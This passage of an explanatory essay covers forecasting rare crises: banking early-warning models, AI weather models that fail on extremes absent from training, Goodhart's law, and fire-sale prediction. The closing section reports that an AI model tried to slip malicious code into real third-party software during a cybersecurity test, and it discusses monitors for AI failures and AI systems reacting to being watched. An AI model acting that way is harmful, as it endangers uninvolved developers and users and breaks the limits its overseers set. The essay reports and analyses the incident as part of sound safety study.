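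Whether an alarm counts as false can depend on the date assigned to the crisis. The trees of Bluwstein and colleagues gave alarms for Japan through much of the late 1980s and into the early 1990s. Their list dates the Japanese crisis to 1997, so these alarms count as false and the crisis counts as missed. Other lists date its start to 1992, which would make some of the alarms correct.

### Combining models instead of choosing one

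If no method wins reliably, a forecaster can run many models and shift weight towards those that have done well. *Answering the Queen* describes such a system, with 26 models that range from logistic regressions on housing or credit data to random forests. In its basic form, the weight of model j is

w_j = e^(−ηL_j) / Σ e^(−ηL_k), summed over all models k

Here L_j is the model's total error so far, and η determines how fast the weights react to errors. With η = 1 and two models whose total errors are 1 and 3, the model with the lower error gets 88% of the weight. If η is 0, all models get equal weight.

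The system is designed to recognise the 12 quarters before a crisis, so it can take three years to find out whether a forecast was right. Until the 2008 crisis began, no model could gain or lose weight based on its forecasts during the build-up.

For France, the models learned from data for 1987 to 2001, which include one systemic crisis, and then made forecasts for 2002 to 2019. The combined probability rose sharply at the start of 2005, exactly three years before the next crisis, and stayed high until that crisis began. Its ranking score was 0.98, compared with 0.79 for an equal-weighted average of the same models. In the United Kingdom, the probability also rose about three years before the crisis, in 2004, but had one false peak in 2011.

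The high score of 0.98 comes from a French test that contains only one systemic crisis. The paper tried four rules for updating the weights, which scored 0.98, 0.92, 0.85 and 0.70 for France. Nobody could have known reliably in 2002 which rule to trust, because there was only one crisis to judge by.

The main French test also used figures that statisticians may have revised later. In a test that used only data as they stood at the time, the score fell to 0.84 and the model gave new false alarms in 2014 and 2018. Its signal before 2008 came only one quarter later than in the main test. This test had half as many variables because the original versions of the credit and housing data were not available, so the lower score may be due more to missing indicators than to revisions.

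### Where the question stands

These studies appeared between 2018 and 2022, and newer work has not settled the matter. Bei and Zhu (2026), in *Forecasting Financial Crises with Public Macro-Demographic Indicators*, compare logistic regression, tree-based models and a neural network designed for time series, and conclude that more transparent models can match or surpass more complex ones. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Economic Crisis Prediction and Early Warning* (2026), a review of 47 studies, is more favorable to machine learning and describes the older methods' out-of-sample accuracy as limited.

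The data in the four main studies end before 2020, so they exclude the bank failures of 2023. Those failures would be hard to use as a test anyway. By late 2022, short-term interest rates in the United States had risen above long-term ones, which is a sign of danger in the models of Bluwstein and colleagues. But they found this sign most worrying when interest rates are low and credit is growing fast, and rates were no longer low. If a model had raised an alarm for the United States, whether the alarm counted as correct would depend on whether the list of crises includes 2023. And no national indicator could have revealed the overvalued bonds at Silicon Valley Bank.

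### What the models recognise

The models mainly detect slow changes common to many crises. In Bluwstein and colleagues' data, credit grew by an average of 6.6 percentage points of GDP over the two years before a crisis, and by 2.1 points over two years in calm periods. Long-term interest rates were on average 0.3 points below short-term rates before a crisis and 0.9 points above them otherwise. These differences are statistically clear, but the two groups overlap heavily. The standard deviation of credit growth was 7.9 points before crises and 5.5 in calm periods, so credit grew faster in many calm years than the pre-crisis average.

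In the logistic regression of Beutel and colleagues, the average probability of being in the build-up to a banking crisis is just under 10%, and credit one standard deviation above its average adds about four percentage points. The model's probability never exceeds 90%, because that would require all its important indicators to be extreme at the same time.

The model does better when it is allowed to abstain. Beutel and colleagues looked only at quarters in which the estimated probability was clearly above or below the alarm threshold. These made up just under half of the quarters in the forward-only test. The model caught 33 of the 39 build-up quarters among them and gave 5 false alarms in 100 calm quarters, although this result too depends mostly on the 2008 crisis. A supervisor could act on the clear signals and investigate further when the probability is close to the threshold.

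These models place a crisis somewhere in a window of one to three years. Like Gabriele's model, they don't try to predict its date or the shock that sets it off. Many of their errors are in timing. Some false alarms in the study by Bluwstein and colleagues came more than two years before a real crisis, and others came when a crisis broke out in other countries but not in the one concerned.

The models are also poor at showing where in the financial system a crisis will start. The trees completely missed six of the 49 crises, and Bluwstein and colleagues trace most of these to causes that national totals don't capture. In 1890 the British bank Barings got into trouble through its lending to Argentina. Sweden's crisis of 1878 came from losses in the railway industry, and Spain's in 1977 followed the liberalisation of its banks after the Franco regime ended.

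Even a correct warning may reveal little about the cause of a crisis. The trees gave a warning for the United States before 2008, mainly because credit was growing fast around the world, but nothing in that warning pointed to structured credit.

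## Whether learned models can forecast events beyond their record: evidence from weather

Violent storms are common enough worldwide that researchers can test whether a model trained on mild cases can predict a severe one. They delete the strongest storms from a model's training data, train it again, and test it on storms like the ones they deleted. There have been too few banking crises for a proper experiment of this kind.

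Unlike early-warning models, AI weather models learn from data that nobody has labeled as build-ups and calm periods. A typical model takes the state of the whole atmosphere, predicts the state six hours later, then uses that prediction as the starting point for the next step. Most of these models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Every six-hour step is a training example, so the years 1979 to 2015 provide about 54,000. Physics-based models, the older kind, calculate each step from the equations of atmospheric motion.

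### Deleting the strongest cyclones

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested FourCastNet, one of the first AI weather models, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the record contains no example. They measured a cyclone's strength by sea-level air pressure in hectopascals (hPa); stronger storms have lower pressure. In the tropics, a pressure below 988 hPa corresponds roughly to a Category 3 to 5 cyclone, and one below 970 hPa to Category 5, the top of the hurricane scale.

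Researchers made five versions of the 1979–2015 data and trained five copies of the model on each, which gave 25 models. Each model took about a week to train on four processors. The test used 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. The five models trained on each version forecast every storm from 51 slightly different starting conditions, which gave 5,100 forecasts per version.

| Training data | What was missing | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
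|---|---|---|
| Complete | Nothing | Fairly accurate, though somewhat too weak |
| Random deletion | A quarter of the data, but no strong cyclones | About the same |
| No strong cyclones | Every moment with pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, also a quarter of the data | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| None in the western Pacific | Moments with such pressure in that basin | Many Pacific storms well below 970 hPa |
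| None in the North Atlantic | Moments with such pressure in that basin | Many Atlantic storms well below 970 hPa |

The random deletion shows that the smaller amount of data did not cause the failure.

In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 miles per hour within a day. Models trained on the complete data predicted this about a day late, but almost all their forecasts reached Category 5. In every forecast from the models trained without strong cyclones, Lee weakened at first and then strengthened very slowly, and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. Anyone relying on these forecasts would have prepared for a moderate Category 3 storm, and nothing in the forecasts indicated that they were wrong.

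The other storms followed the same pattern. When a forecast started from a cyclone stronger than any in the training data, the model predicted that the cyclone would weaken towards the range in that data. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down.

The usual scores would not have revealed the problem, because the models trained without strong cyclones were about as accurate as the others on global weather, tropical weather and weaker cyclones. They also predicted the paths of the Category 5 storms about equally well, since the large-scale winds that steer a cyclone are not rare.

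### What a model can learn from other places

Models trained without one basin's strong cyclones made worse forecasts there, but still predicted that every test storm in that basin would intensify. In the western Pacific, they matched the models trained on complete data for 3 of 13 storms. Sun and colleagues think the remaining gap may come from having fewer strong cyclones to learn from. They found the transfer between basins surprising because the inputs implicitly contain information about location.

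The data without strong tropical cyclones still contained many storms from outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these did not help the model at all. Heat released by condensing moisture drives tropical cyclones, whereas storms further from the equator get their energy from temperature contrasts. Low pressure is much more closely related to strong wind in the tropics than elsewhere. The model therefore needed severe examples with the same mechanism, not just equally extreme readings of one indicator.

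The missing training examples explain the failure better than FourCastNet's inability to reproduce the balance between pressure and wind found in real tropical cyclones. The models trained on complete data also failed to reproduce this balance near the storm's centre, yet they predicted Category 5 storms fairly well.

The experiment covers one model and one kind of extreme weather. Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to have the same limitation because they learn in much the same way, but say that training on weaker examples may be enough for some other extremes. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar result from 2019, when Scher and Messori showed that a neural network could reproduce a simple chaotic system almost perfectly if trained on its full range. When they left part of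 that range out of training, the network did very poorly there.

A storm in Dubai seemed at first to contradict these findings. On 16 April 2024, one station in the United Arab Emirates recorded 259.5 mm of rain in 24 hours, reportedly a national record. Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier report in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* that Dubai Airport received 144 mm, as much as it normally gets in a year and a half.

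Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, tested how well three AI models predicted Dubai's extreme rainfall of April 2024. In the ERA5 reanalysis, an average of 60 mm fell in 12 hours over a 100 by 100 km square, where the maximum in the training data was 33 mm. GraphCast and AIFS both predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead, and GraphCast predicted more than 40 mm eight days ahead. FuXi got the timing and location right but predicted less than the training maximum of 33 mm.

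The study considers two explanations for the successful forecasts: the models extended patterns from weaker local storms (extrapolation), or they learned from equally strong storms elsewhere (translocation). The training data contained many storms of the same type at similar latitudes with at least as much rain as Dubai's. Further tests, including some that continued the models' training on altered data, supported translocation and found no evidence of extrapolation. This evidence is less direct than that from the cyclone experiment, because retraining these larger models from scratch would have required too much computation.

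An event can therefore be unprecedented in one region or in the whole world. A global model may forecast a locally unprecedented event well if the same mechanism has produced equally severe events elsewhere. This is not guaranteed, because FuXi learned from the same reconstruction of past weather and still predicted far too little rain.

### The dispute over record-breaking weather

Single storms prove little about how models handle records in general, so *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) examined all land outside Antarctica. It defined a record as a value beyond anything in ERA5 for the same location and calendar month between 1979 and 2017. The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each grid point and time is counted separately, so one heatwave can contribute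 thousands of records.

Zhang and colleagues compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model. Across all days, the AI models were mostly more accurate, but HRES did better on record-breaking events at nearly all lead times. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. The AI models also tended to make errors on the same events, so agreement among several of them is less reassuring than it seems. Co-author Sebastian Engelke concluded in a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) that for the most extreme events "physics-based models remain indispensable".

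Wessel, Spuler and colleagues reported in October 2026 that probabilistic AI models forecast record-breaking heat better than numerical weather prediction models, contrary to earlier comparisons (*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*). They argue that much of AI's apparent weakness came from how researchers had compared the models.

### Why an average looks bad on extreme days

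The atmosphere is chaotic, so small uncertainties about today allow many different outcomes next week. Developers train models like GraphCast to minimize squared error, and the forecast that minimizes it is the average of the possible outcomes. That average is milder than the most extreme outcomes. HRES instead calculates one possible outcome, which may be extreme.

Suppose the temperature on a certain date varies around its normal value with a standard deviation of 4°C. A simulation predicts it with random errors that have a standard deviation of 2°C, however hot the day turns out to be. To minimize squared error, a forecaster should multiply the simulated temperature's distance from normal by 4²/(4² + 2²) = 0.8, which moves the forecast towards normal.

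| Forecast | Typical error on all days | Typical error on days 10°C above normal | Average bias on those days |
|---|---|---|---|
| The simulation | 2.0°C | 2.0°C | None |
| The simulation moved towards normal | 1.8°C | 2.6°C | 2°C too low |

The two forecasts contain the same information, because anyone can convert one into the other. The adjusted forecast is better over all days combined but worse on the hottest days. Its bias grows in proportion to the temperature's departure from normal, reaching 3°C on a day 15°C above normal. Zhang and colleagues interpreted this pattern as a failure to extrapolate, but here it appears without any such failure.

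One way to remove this difference is to adjust every model's forecasts by the same statistical method before comparing them. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) did this and found GraphCast and FuXi more informative than the physics-based model in most settings, even at record-level thresholds. But the method fits the adjustment to the same data it uses for scoring, so forecasters might not achieve the same gains on future records.

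The averaging argument does not explain the results of the cyclone experiment, because Sun and colleagues used the same training method for every copy of FourCastNet, and the copies trained on complete data did predict Category 5 storms.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring forecasts only on the disasters that happened is also misleading. Suppose a disaster occurs on 10 days out of 1,000. One forecaster predicts a disaster every day and is right on all 10. Another predicts 7 of the 10 and gives 5 false alarms. A test that includes only the 10 disaster days ranks the first forecaster higher, even though its forecasts are useless. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma, because such a test encourages honest forecasters to exaggerate.

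The remedy is to score all days with a rule that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the probability they believe. One such rule is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the predicted probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. In the example, someone who predicts a disaster with certainty every day scores 0.99, while someone who always gives a probability of 1% scores 0.0099.

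Zhang and colleagues took steps against the dilemma. They counted false alarms as well as missed records, and HRES still had higher precision at the same recall. HRES also did better in a test on cases where both it and a version of GraphCast predicted a record. The dilemma alone therefore doesn't explain their result.

How HRES compares with the AI models depends on which data count as the truth. Zhang and colleagues followed the usual practice of checking the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's own operational analysis. They also checked both kinds of model against the operational analysis, and HRES did better there too. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) repeated the study on a coarser grid, using both datasets. For forecasts of heat and cold records two days ahead, HRES had the smallest errors against the operational analysis, but all three AI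 models had smaller errors than HRES against ERA5. For wind, HRES had smaller errors on the records that occurred with either dataset.

### What the probabilistic tests found

Newer AI models avoid the problem with averages by producing an ensemble of forecasts, each a different possible outcome. If 10 of 50 forecasts exceed the old record, the predicted probability of a new record is 20%. Wessel and colleagues compared two such models, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on forecasts of heat over land in 2022. They also tested a version of the physics-based ensemble corrected with a simple formula, which they fitted to its forecasts from 2018 and 2019.

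| Ensemble | Heat records above every forecast | Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45% | – |
| Physics-based, corrected | 9–16% | 14% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% |

The ranges in the middle column cover lead times from half a day to five days. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature exceeded all 50 physics-based forecasts made 12 hours earlier, while the AI models gave substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one.

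The corrected physics-based ensemble did as well as the AI models on the share of records missed, partly because it predicted records too often. Records occurred only 72% as often as it predicted, compared with 97% for WeatherNext 2. The Brier score reflects this difference because it counts false alarms, which the share of missed records does not.

The choice of reference data matters here too. ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records for 2022 and the operational analysis contains 795,818, but only 317,268 are in both. Against ERA5, the AI models lost most of their advantage, and three days ahead the physics-based ensemble predicted records better. Wessel and colleagues therefore also checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% and WeatherGen by 7%. This supports their main result, but with a smaller margin.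 About half of the station records were still above every AI forecast, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble. (Part of the reason may be that a forecast for a whole grid cell can't capture conditions at one station.)

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind, including records broken by large margins. Their score combines the probability of a record with its severity. For heat two days ahead, the AI models beat the physics-based ensemble by 18–34% at the old record, and by 55–62% at a threshold two local standard deviations beyond it. But only 28 readings in the whole year exceeded the higher threshold, and neighbouring readings may belong to the same heatwave.

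Much of the gain came from fewer false alarms. When the threshold was the old record, days when the record was not broken accounted for about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement. The physics-based ensemble predicted heat beyond the higher threshold about eight times too often. On the 28 readings that exceeded that threshold, WeatherNext 2 was 18% worse than the ensemble, although comparing only such cases favours models that overpredict extremes. Van Velthoven and colleagues add that the ensemble may have scored worse because ERA5, which they used to define the records, has a slightly different climate from the physics-based model.

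The AI models also forecast extreme cold better than the physics-based ensemble did. Their results for wind were mixed. One small model was worse than the ensemble throughout, and two others lost their advantage on the most extreme winds at longer lead times.

The benefit of fewer false alarms depends on what precautions cost. Messori and colleagues describe an analysis by Olivetti and colleagues that compared HRES with the AI model AIFS. HRES detected more of the extremes, while AIFS gave fewer false alarms. HRES was more valuable where protection is cheap compared with the possible loss, and AIFS was more valuable where it is expensive.

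For tropical cyclones, skill similarly differs between location and wind strength. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested probabilistic models on 178 cyclones. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, forecast location better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could score in 2025, but it underestimated the strongest winds. ERA5, on which FGN was first trained, also makes cyclone winds too weak, and FGN kept part of this bias even after its developers continued training it on better data.

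Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 peer-reviewed studies in November 2026 and concluded that physics-based models are generally still better at forecasting record-breaking events. Their conclusion is compatible with the October results, because the review excluded preprints, and almost all the record tests in it used models that predict an average. Together, the evidence no longer supports the general claim that AI models fail beyond local records. For heat, the best AI models are now at least competitive with physics-based models and probably better.

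None of the October tests shows that a model can predict something that has never happened anywhere. A record high in London may be an ordinary temperature in Madrid, and a global model is trained on data from both. Wessel and colleagues say that their results do not rule out a failure to extrapolate, and they suggest testing for one by deleting extremes from the training data. Among these studies, the cyclone experiment is the most direct evidence on whether models can predict unprecedented events.

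### Generated storms as training data

If a model can't predict events that its training data lack, researchers could add those events artificially. Sun and colleagues point out that giving rare storms more weight does nothing if the training data contain none. They consider physics-based simulations more promising. A researcher can run many simulations, select those that seem to be heading towards an extreme, and restart them with small changes until some produce storms stronger than any on record. The simulations' physical equations ensure that these storms are at least physically possible. Zhang and colleagues also recommend this approach.

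An AI model trained on the same short record is a more doubtful source, because its output may contain no reliable information about storms stronger than those in the record. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a model can go beyond its record. Their model, StormGen, takes the first hours of a storm in south-east Texas and generates many possible continuations of the rain. They trained it without the 96 most extreme storm sequences, including Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017. StormGen then generated 32 continuations for each of these. For a typical storm, about a third of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both the real duration and the real peak rainfall.

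StormGen's task was easier than FourCastNet's, although the result looks like the extrapolation that FourCastNet failed to achieve. Tsao and colleagues had instructed StormGen to generate an extreme storm, so their test showed that it can produce plausible extremes on request. They did not test whether it could identify which storms would become extreme, which an early-warning model must do.

Generated storms also need calibration. For two catchments in Houston, StormGen's median estimate of Harvey's rainfall over 24 hours was 268 mm, compared with 168 mm in the reference data. Tsao and colleagues report that the model tends to generate longer and wetter storms, and say that the results should be treated as scenarios, not as extra years of record. Engineers can use them to check whether a drainage system would cope with such a storm, but not to estimate how often one occurs.

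### What carries over to other catastrophes

Other fields can use the design of the cyclone experiment. The strictest random test by Bluwstein and colleagues did something similar with banking crises and also lowered the scores. An AI developer could withhold the most severe incidents from a monitor's training data, then check whether the monitor detects them. If it doesn't, its good results on minor incidents are weak evidence that it would detect major ones. The cyclone models' good scores on weaker storms did not predict how well they forecast Category 5 storms.

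The success in Dubai is harder to repeat in other fields, because it depended on severe examples from other places with the same mechanism. A banking supervisor may find such examples in other countries' crises, as long as the next crisis has a familiar cause. For loss of control of an AI system, there are no severe examples anywhere. Industrial accidents or betrayals by employees may resemble it in some respects, but they could have a different mechanism, as the storms outside the tropics did despite having the right pressure.

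Weather forecasters also have a reliable alternative to learning from past data. The equations of atmospheric motion apply to storms of any strength, so forecasters can compare AI models with a physics-based model and use the physics-based model to simulate realistic extremes. No equations of comparable accuracy exist for banking panics or the behaviour of advanced AI systems.

Forecasters can also correct their mistakes quickly, because they make new forecasts every day and can compare them within days with measurements from thousands of places. Two years of past forecasts were enough for Wessel and colleagues to correct most of the physics-based ensemble's tendency to miss heat records. A country would wait generations for even a few such checks on a model of banking crises. Even with plentiful weather data, researchers disagreed about which models predict records better, partly because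 their datasets differed on which records had occurred. Lists of banking crises also differ on which crises occurred, and they contain far fewer cases.

Finally, a hurricane does not change course because of a forecast, whereas banks and AI systems may react to being monitored.

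## How warnings and countermeasures change what is being predicted

If a supervisor publishes a warning about a weak bank, depositors may take their money out and cause the bank to fail. The warning then counts as correct, although the bank might have survived without it. If the warning instead leads to action that saves the bank, it later looks like a false alarm.

A model's track record depends partly on what people do with its alarms. Suppose a model flags 100 banks, 20 of which would fail if nobody reacted. If publishing the alarms sets off runs that destroy another 30 of the flagged banks, 50 fail and the model's precision is 50%. If supervisors instead act quietly and save 15 of the 20, only 5 fail and the same model's precision is 5%.

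### Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, formulated Goodhart's law in the mid-1970s about targets for the money supply, but it applies to any number used for control. When a number brings a reward or a penalty, people look for the easiest way to change it, which often leaves the underlying risk as it was. In 2008, investors and rating agencies watched how much investment banks had borrowed relative to their capital. Just before the reporting dates in the first half of that year, Lehman Brothers moved about $50 billion of assets off its balance sheet, and it took them back a few days later. This lowered its reported borrowing without reducing the risk to the bank.

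The Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976, is that people decide what to do partly on the basis of the policy they expect, so a relation estimated under one policy may fail under another, even if everyone reports honestly. In the 1950s and 1960s, for example, high inflation tended to go with low unemployment. When governments accepted more inflation to try to reduce unemployment, workers and firms came to expect it and built it into wages and prices. In the 1970s inflation and unemployment rose together.

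Both problems change P(y|x), the probability of a build-up given the indicators. An invented example shows the effect of a single penalty. Among 1,000 banks, 100 are fragile and 900 are sound, and a supervisor uses reported borrowing above a certain threshold as the alarm. At first, 80 fragile banks and 90 sound ones are above the threshold. The supervisor then imposes a surcharge on every bank above it. Of the 80 fragile banks, 10 respond by becoming sound, 60 stay fragile but adjust their reported figures to get below the threshold, and 10 stay above it. Of the 90 sound banks, 45 also get below it.

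| | Before the penalty | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile banks above the line | 80 of 100 | 10 of 90 |
| Sound banks above the line | 90 of 900 | 45 of 910 |
| Recall | 80% | 11% |
| Precision | 47% | 18% |
| Fragile share of banks below the line | 2.4% | 8.5% |

The penalty made ten banks safer. But most fragile banks now look sound, and a bank below the line is three and a half times as likely to be fragile as before. A modeller who still has only the old data can't detect these changes until more banks fail, which may take decades.

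According to Danielsson and Uthemann, economists responded to the Lucas critique by moving from large systems of equations based on statistical correlations to smaller models of what people believe and how they respond to policy. Danielsson and Uthemann leave open whether large neural networks could learn these responses directly; doing so would require data from past policy experiments. A network could learn how banks react to a small change in capital rules, since authorities have changed those rules many times. Learning how banks react in a severe crisis would be harder because, as Daníelsson points out, the reactions of markets and authorities stay hidden until there is stress.

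### Predicting who will sell

Prediction may still be useful where people react to it. The main argument for this comes from Clayton and Coppola (2026), in *The Optimal Use of AI in Financial Regulation*, a revision of their *Financial Regulation and AI* (2025). They study investors other than banks, such as pension funds, hedge funds and exchange-traded funds. In a crisis, many of these investors may have to sell the same assets at once. The price then collapses, which can force others to sell too. Economists call this a fire sale.

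Clayton and Coppola treat the financial system as a network in which a line connects each investor to every security it holds. Two funds that have never dealt with each other are linked if they own the same bond, because a forced sale by one lowers the bond's value for the other. Their model, a type of neural network called a graph transformer, learns a short numerical description of each investor and each security from these connections.

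The 2025 version trained the model on quarterly holdings data to fill in hidden holdings and to predict the pattern of the next trades. To avoid overfitting, it did not train the model to predict fire sales. The model has about 3.6 million adjustable parameters, fewer than 1% of the number of possible investor-asset pairs, so it can't memorise who owns what.

The model's estimates of hidden holdings had a correlation of more than 90% with the real ones. Forecasting trades was much harder, and Clayton and Coppola report nearly 30% accuracy on new data. Although the training data ended in 2019, the model forecast the pattern of trades in the early 2020 market crash with what they call good accuracy.

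The 2026 revision covers investors with nearly $40 trillion in wealth. Clayton and Coppola report that the model forecasts trading substantially better than existing approaches in out-of-sample tests, including in crises. Some assets lose far more value than others under stress, and the model explains more than ten times as much of this variation as traditional approaches do. Most of the variation may still be unexplained if traditional approaches explained very little of it. The model also outperforms existing measures of how much risk each institution poses to the system.

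The model estimates what each investor would sell under stress, not whether or when a crisis will come. It can therefore learn from every investor's trades in every quarter, while a model that predicts banking crises has only one positive case per country every few decades. This approach assumes that the links between investors in ordinary quarters also matter under stress. The 2020 crash supports that assumption, but it was a single global shock, so the thousands of trades within it are not independent tests.

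Clayton and Coppola also withheld entire asset classes from training, much as the cyclone researchers withheld strong storms. The model still produced informative estimates for them because it applies the same learned rules to every asset and describes each asset by its connections. If funds that sell quickly under pressure hold most of a new kind of bond, the model can infer that the bond's price is vulnerable.

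That result is relevant to the objection that each crisis starts in an instrument nobody was watching, but the withheld assets were new only to the model. Investors had traded them for years and adjusted their other holdings accordingly. An instrument that was new to investors as well might attract different buyers or fail for a reason unrelated to who owns it. The model also requires a record of holdings, which nobody had for the whole structured-credit market before 2008.

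### Why a forecast can help even when investors respond

The theory behind the model has three stages. Investors first choose their portfolios. Then some of them have to sell assets early to buyers who can make less use of them, and prices fall as sales increase. Finally, the remaining assets pay out. In the second stage, the regulator can tax sales of particular assets, but it does not know exactly how much investors will sell or how well the tax will work. Before acting, it can consult a model that reduces one or both of these uncertainties.

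A simplified version shows why even a purely predictive model helps. Let s be the amount of forced selling in a market, b the effect of the intervention, and τ its strength. Suppose the benefit to society is b·s·τ and the cost of intervening is τ²/2. If b and s are independent, the best strength is the expected value of b times the expected value of s. Now let b and s each be 0 or 2 with equal probability.

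| What the regulator knows | Average net gain |
|---|---|
| Only the averages | 0.5 |
| How much investors will sell (s) | 1 |
| How well the intervention works (b) | 1 |
| Both | 2 |

A regulator that knows only the averages must intervene with strength 1 every time, even when nobody is selling. A forecast of s lets it intervene with strength 2 when there is selling and stay out otherwise, which doubles the gain. If the regulator also knows the effect of its intervention, the same forecast adds 1 to the gain instead of 0.5. Clayton and Coppola call prediction and causal knowledge complementary because each is more useful when the regulator has the other. A precise forecast helps most in markets where the regulator has good reason to believe that intervention works, and it doesn't help where intervention is known to have no effect.

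Their investors also anticipate the regulator's actions, so the Lucas critique applies. If they expect a tax on selling an asset in a crisis, they find the asset less attractive and buy less of it, which makes a fire sale less likely. But they also expect the intervention to support the price, which makes the asset more attractive and can lead them to take more risk. This second effect can be especially strong when the regulator can't reach some holders.

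More accurate targeting doesn't necessarily increase investors' temptation to buy. In practice, authorities often subsidize investors for holding assets instead of taxing sales, and the prospect of a subsidy gives investors an extra reason to buy. Clayton and Coppola show that this extra incentive depends on the expected size of the subsidy. In the simplified example, the average strength of intervention is 1 with or without the forecast, because a regulator with the forecast intervenes at strength 2 half the time and 0 the other half. The forecast therefore changes where the help goes without changing the average amount investors can expect.

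In the theory, each investor responds to the expected policy but takes the regulator's choice of model as given, and nobody tries to deceive the model. But in *AI could spot the next financial crisis*, an article from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, Coppola warns that investors may respond by taking their risks where the regulator sees less. The theory offers a partial remedy, in which the regulator discourages investors in advance from holding assets about which precise information is costly to get, but this helps only if the regulator can tell which assets those are.

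The forecasts have not been tested against this problem either, because the test data came from a period when no regulator was acting on the model. The forecasts might be less accurate if one did. Clayton and Coppola therefore have a good answer to the claim that reacting to predictions makes them worthless, but they don't show how accurate the forecasts would remain.

### When AI systems do the trading

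AI may leave regulators much less time to intervene during a fire sale. In the 2025 revision of their work on financial crises, Danielsson and Uthemann use game theory to argue that AI would make crises faster and more severe. In their account, AI would amplify the existing causes of crises, rather than add a new one, because AI systems process information better, act quickly, rely on common data, and have incentives to act alike.

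Daníelsson describes the mechanism as a choice between running and staying. After a small shock, traders usually do best to hold on or even buy at the lower price. If the shock is serious enough to threaten bankruptcy, they do best to sell before everyone else, because the first sellers get the best prices and the last may fail. Whether a shock is that serious depends on what others will do. If each trader expects the rest to sell, each does best by selling, even if the system would have survived had they all stayed.

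People take time to reach that conclusion, and they disagree, which slows a panic. AI systems could reach it almost immediately, and systems from the same few suppliers may reach it at the same time. Daníelsson expects crises to unfold in minutes or hours instead of the days or weeks they used to take.

The same AI systems would steady the market whenever they stay in it. A market full of them could therefore look calmer in ordinary times and still collapse faster in a crisis. A model that had learned to treat calm as safety would be wrong about such a market, and past data can't correct it, because AI systems did not dominate trading in any of the crises on record. There are partial precedents, such as the automatic selling strategies that contributed to the crash of 19 October 1987. But the claim that collapses would be faster rests on reasoning about incentives, so we don't know how large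 the effect would be.

If AI shortens a panic to an hour, a warning based on signs of panic would come too late for a committee to meet. A model that recognises a credit boom one to three years before a crisis would still be nearly as useful, provided that AI does not also change how booms develop.

Daníelsson therefore suggests that central banks commit in advance to lend or buy automatically once a published trigger is reached, such as a 10% fall in prices. Private AI systems would then have no reason to settle on a strategy that pays only if prices fall by 20%. The authorities would be using the reaction to their policy to prevent the crisis. A badly designed trigger would instead encourage traders to push prices down by 10% to get the central bank's support.

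### AI models that change every few months

Bank supervisors watch institutions that last for decades, whereas the systems an AI safety team watches may be gone before it has finished investigating them. Within five months in 2026, METR published evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 (9 June), Mythos 5.1 (1 September) and Mythos 5.2 (9 November). METR judged Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above its predecessor on tasks with checkable answers. Even the ranking of one company's models can shift in weeks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, states that this model matched or exceeded the three-week-old Mythos 5.1 on many evaluations.

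Suppose a failure occurs on average twice a year in a model in full use. If a new version replaces the model after 12 weeks, there is a 63% chance that the failure never occurs in the old one. So a record of failures has to combine several versions, which may differ in the respect that matters. The 698 incidents that Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected up to March 2026 all predate the release of Mythos 5.

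Investigations also take time. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into real software whose developers had nothing to do with the test. AISI published its study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), on 23 October. By then Mythos 5.1 had been out for seven weeks, and Mythos 5.2 followed 17 days after the study.

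Old incidents can still be evidence about new models. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour in other models, including some from other companies, so the problem was not limited to one version. Anthropic also treated incidents as relevant to later models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm due to misalignment from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

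Incidents lead to countermeasures. A developer who learns of a failure will normally try to train it out of the next model. If the failure then stops appearing, its cause may be gone, or the training may have removed only the known symptom. Relevant capabilities and tendencies may also change suddenly with scale, which Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limits of its own assessment. The pace of AI development may increase further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cites METR's estimate that AI is speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9.

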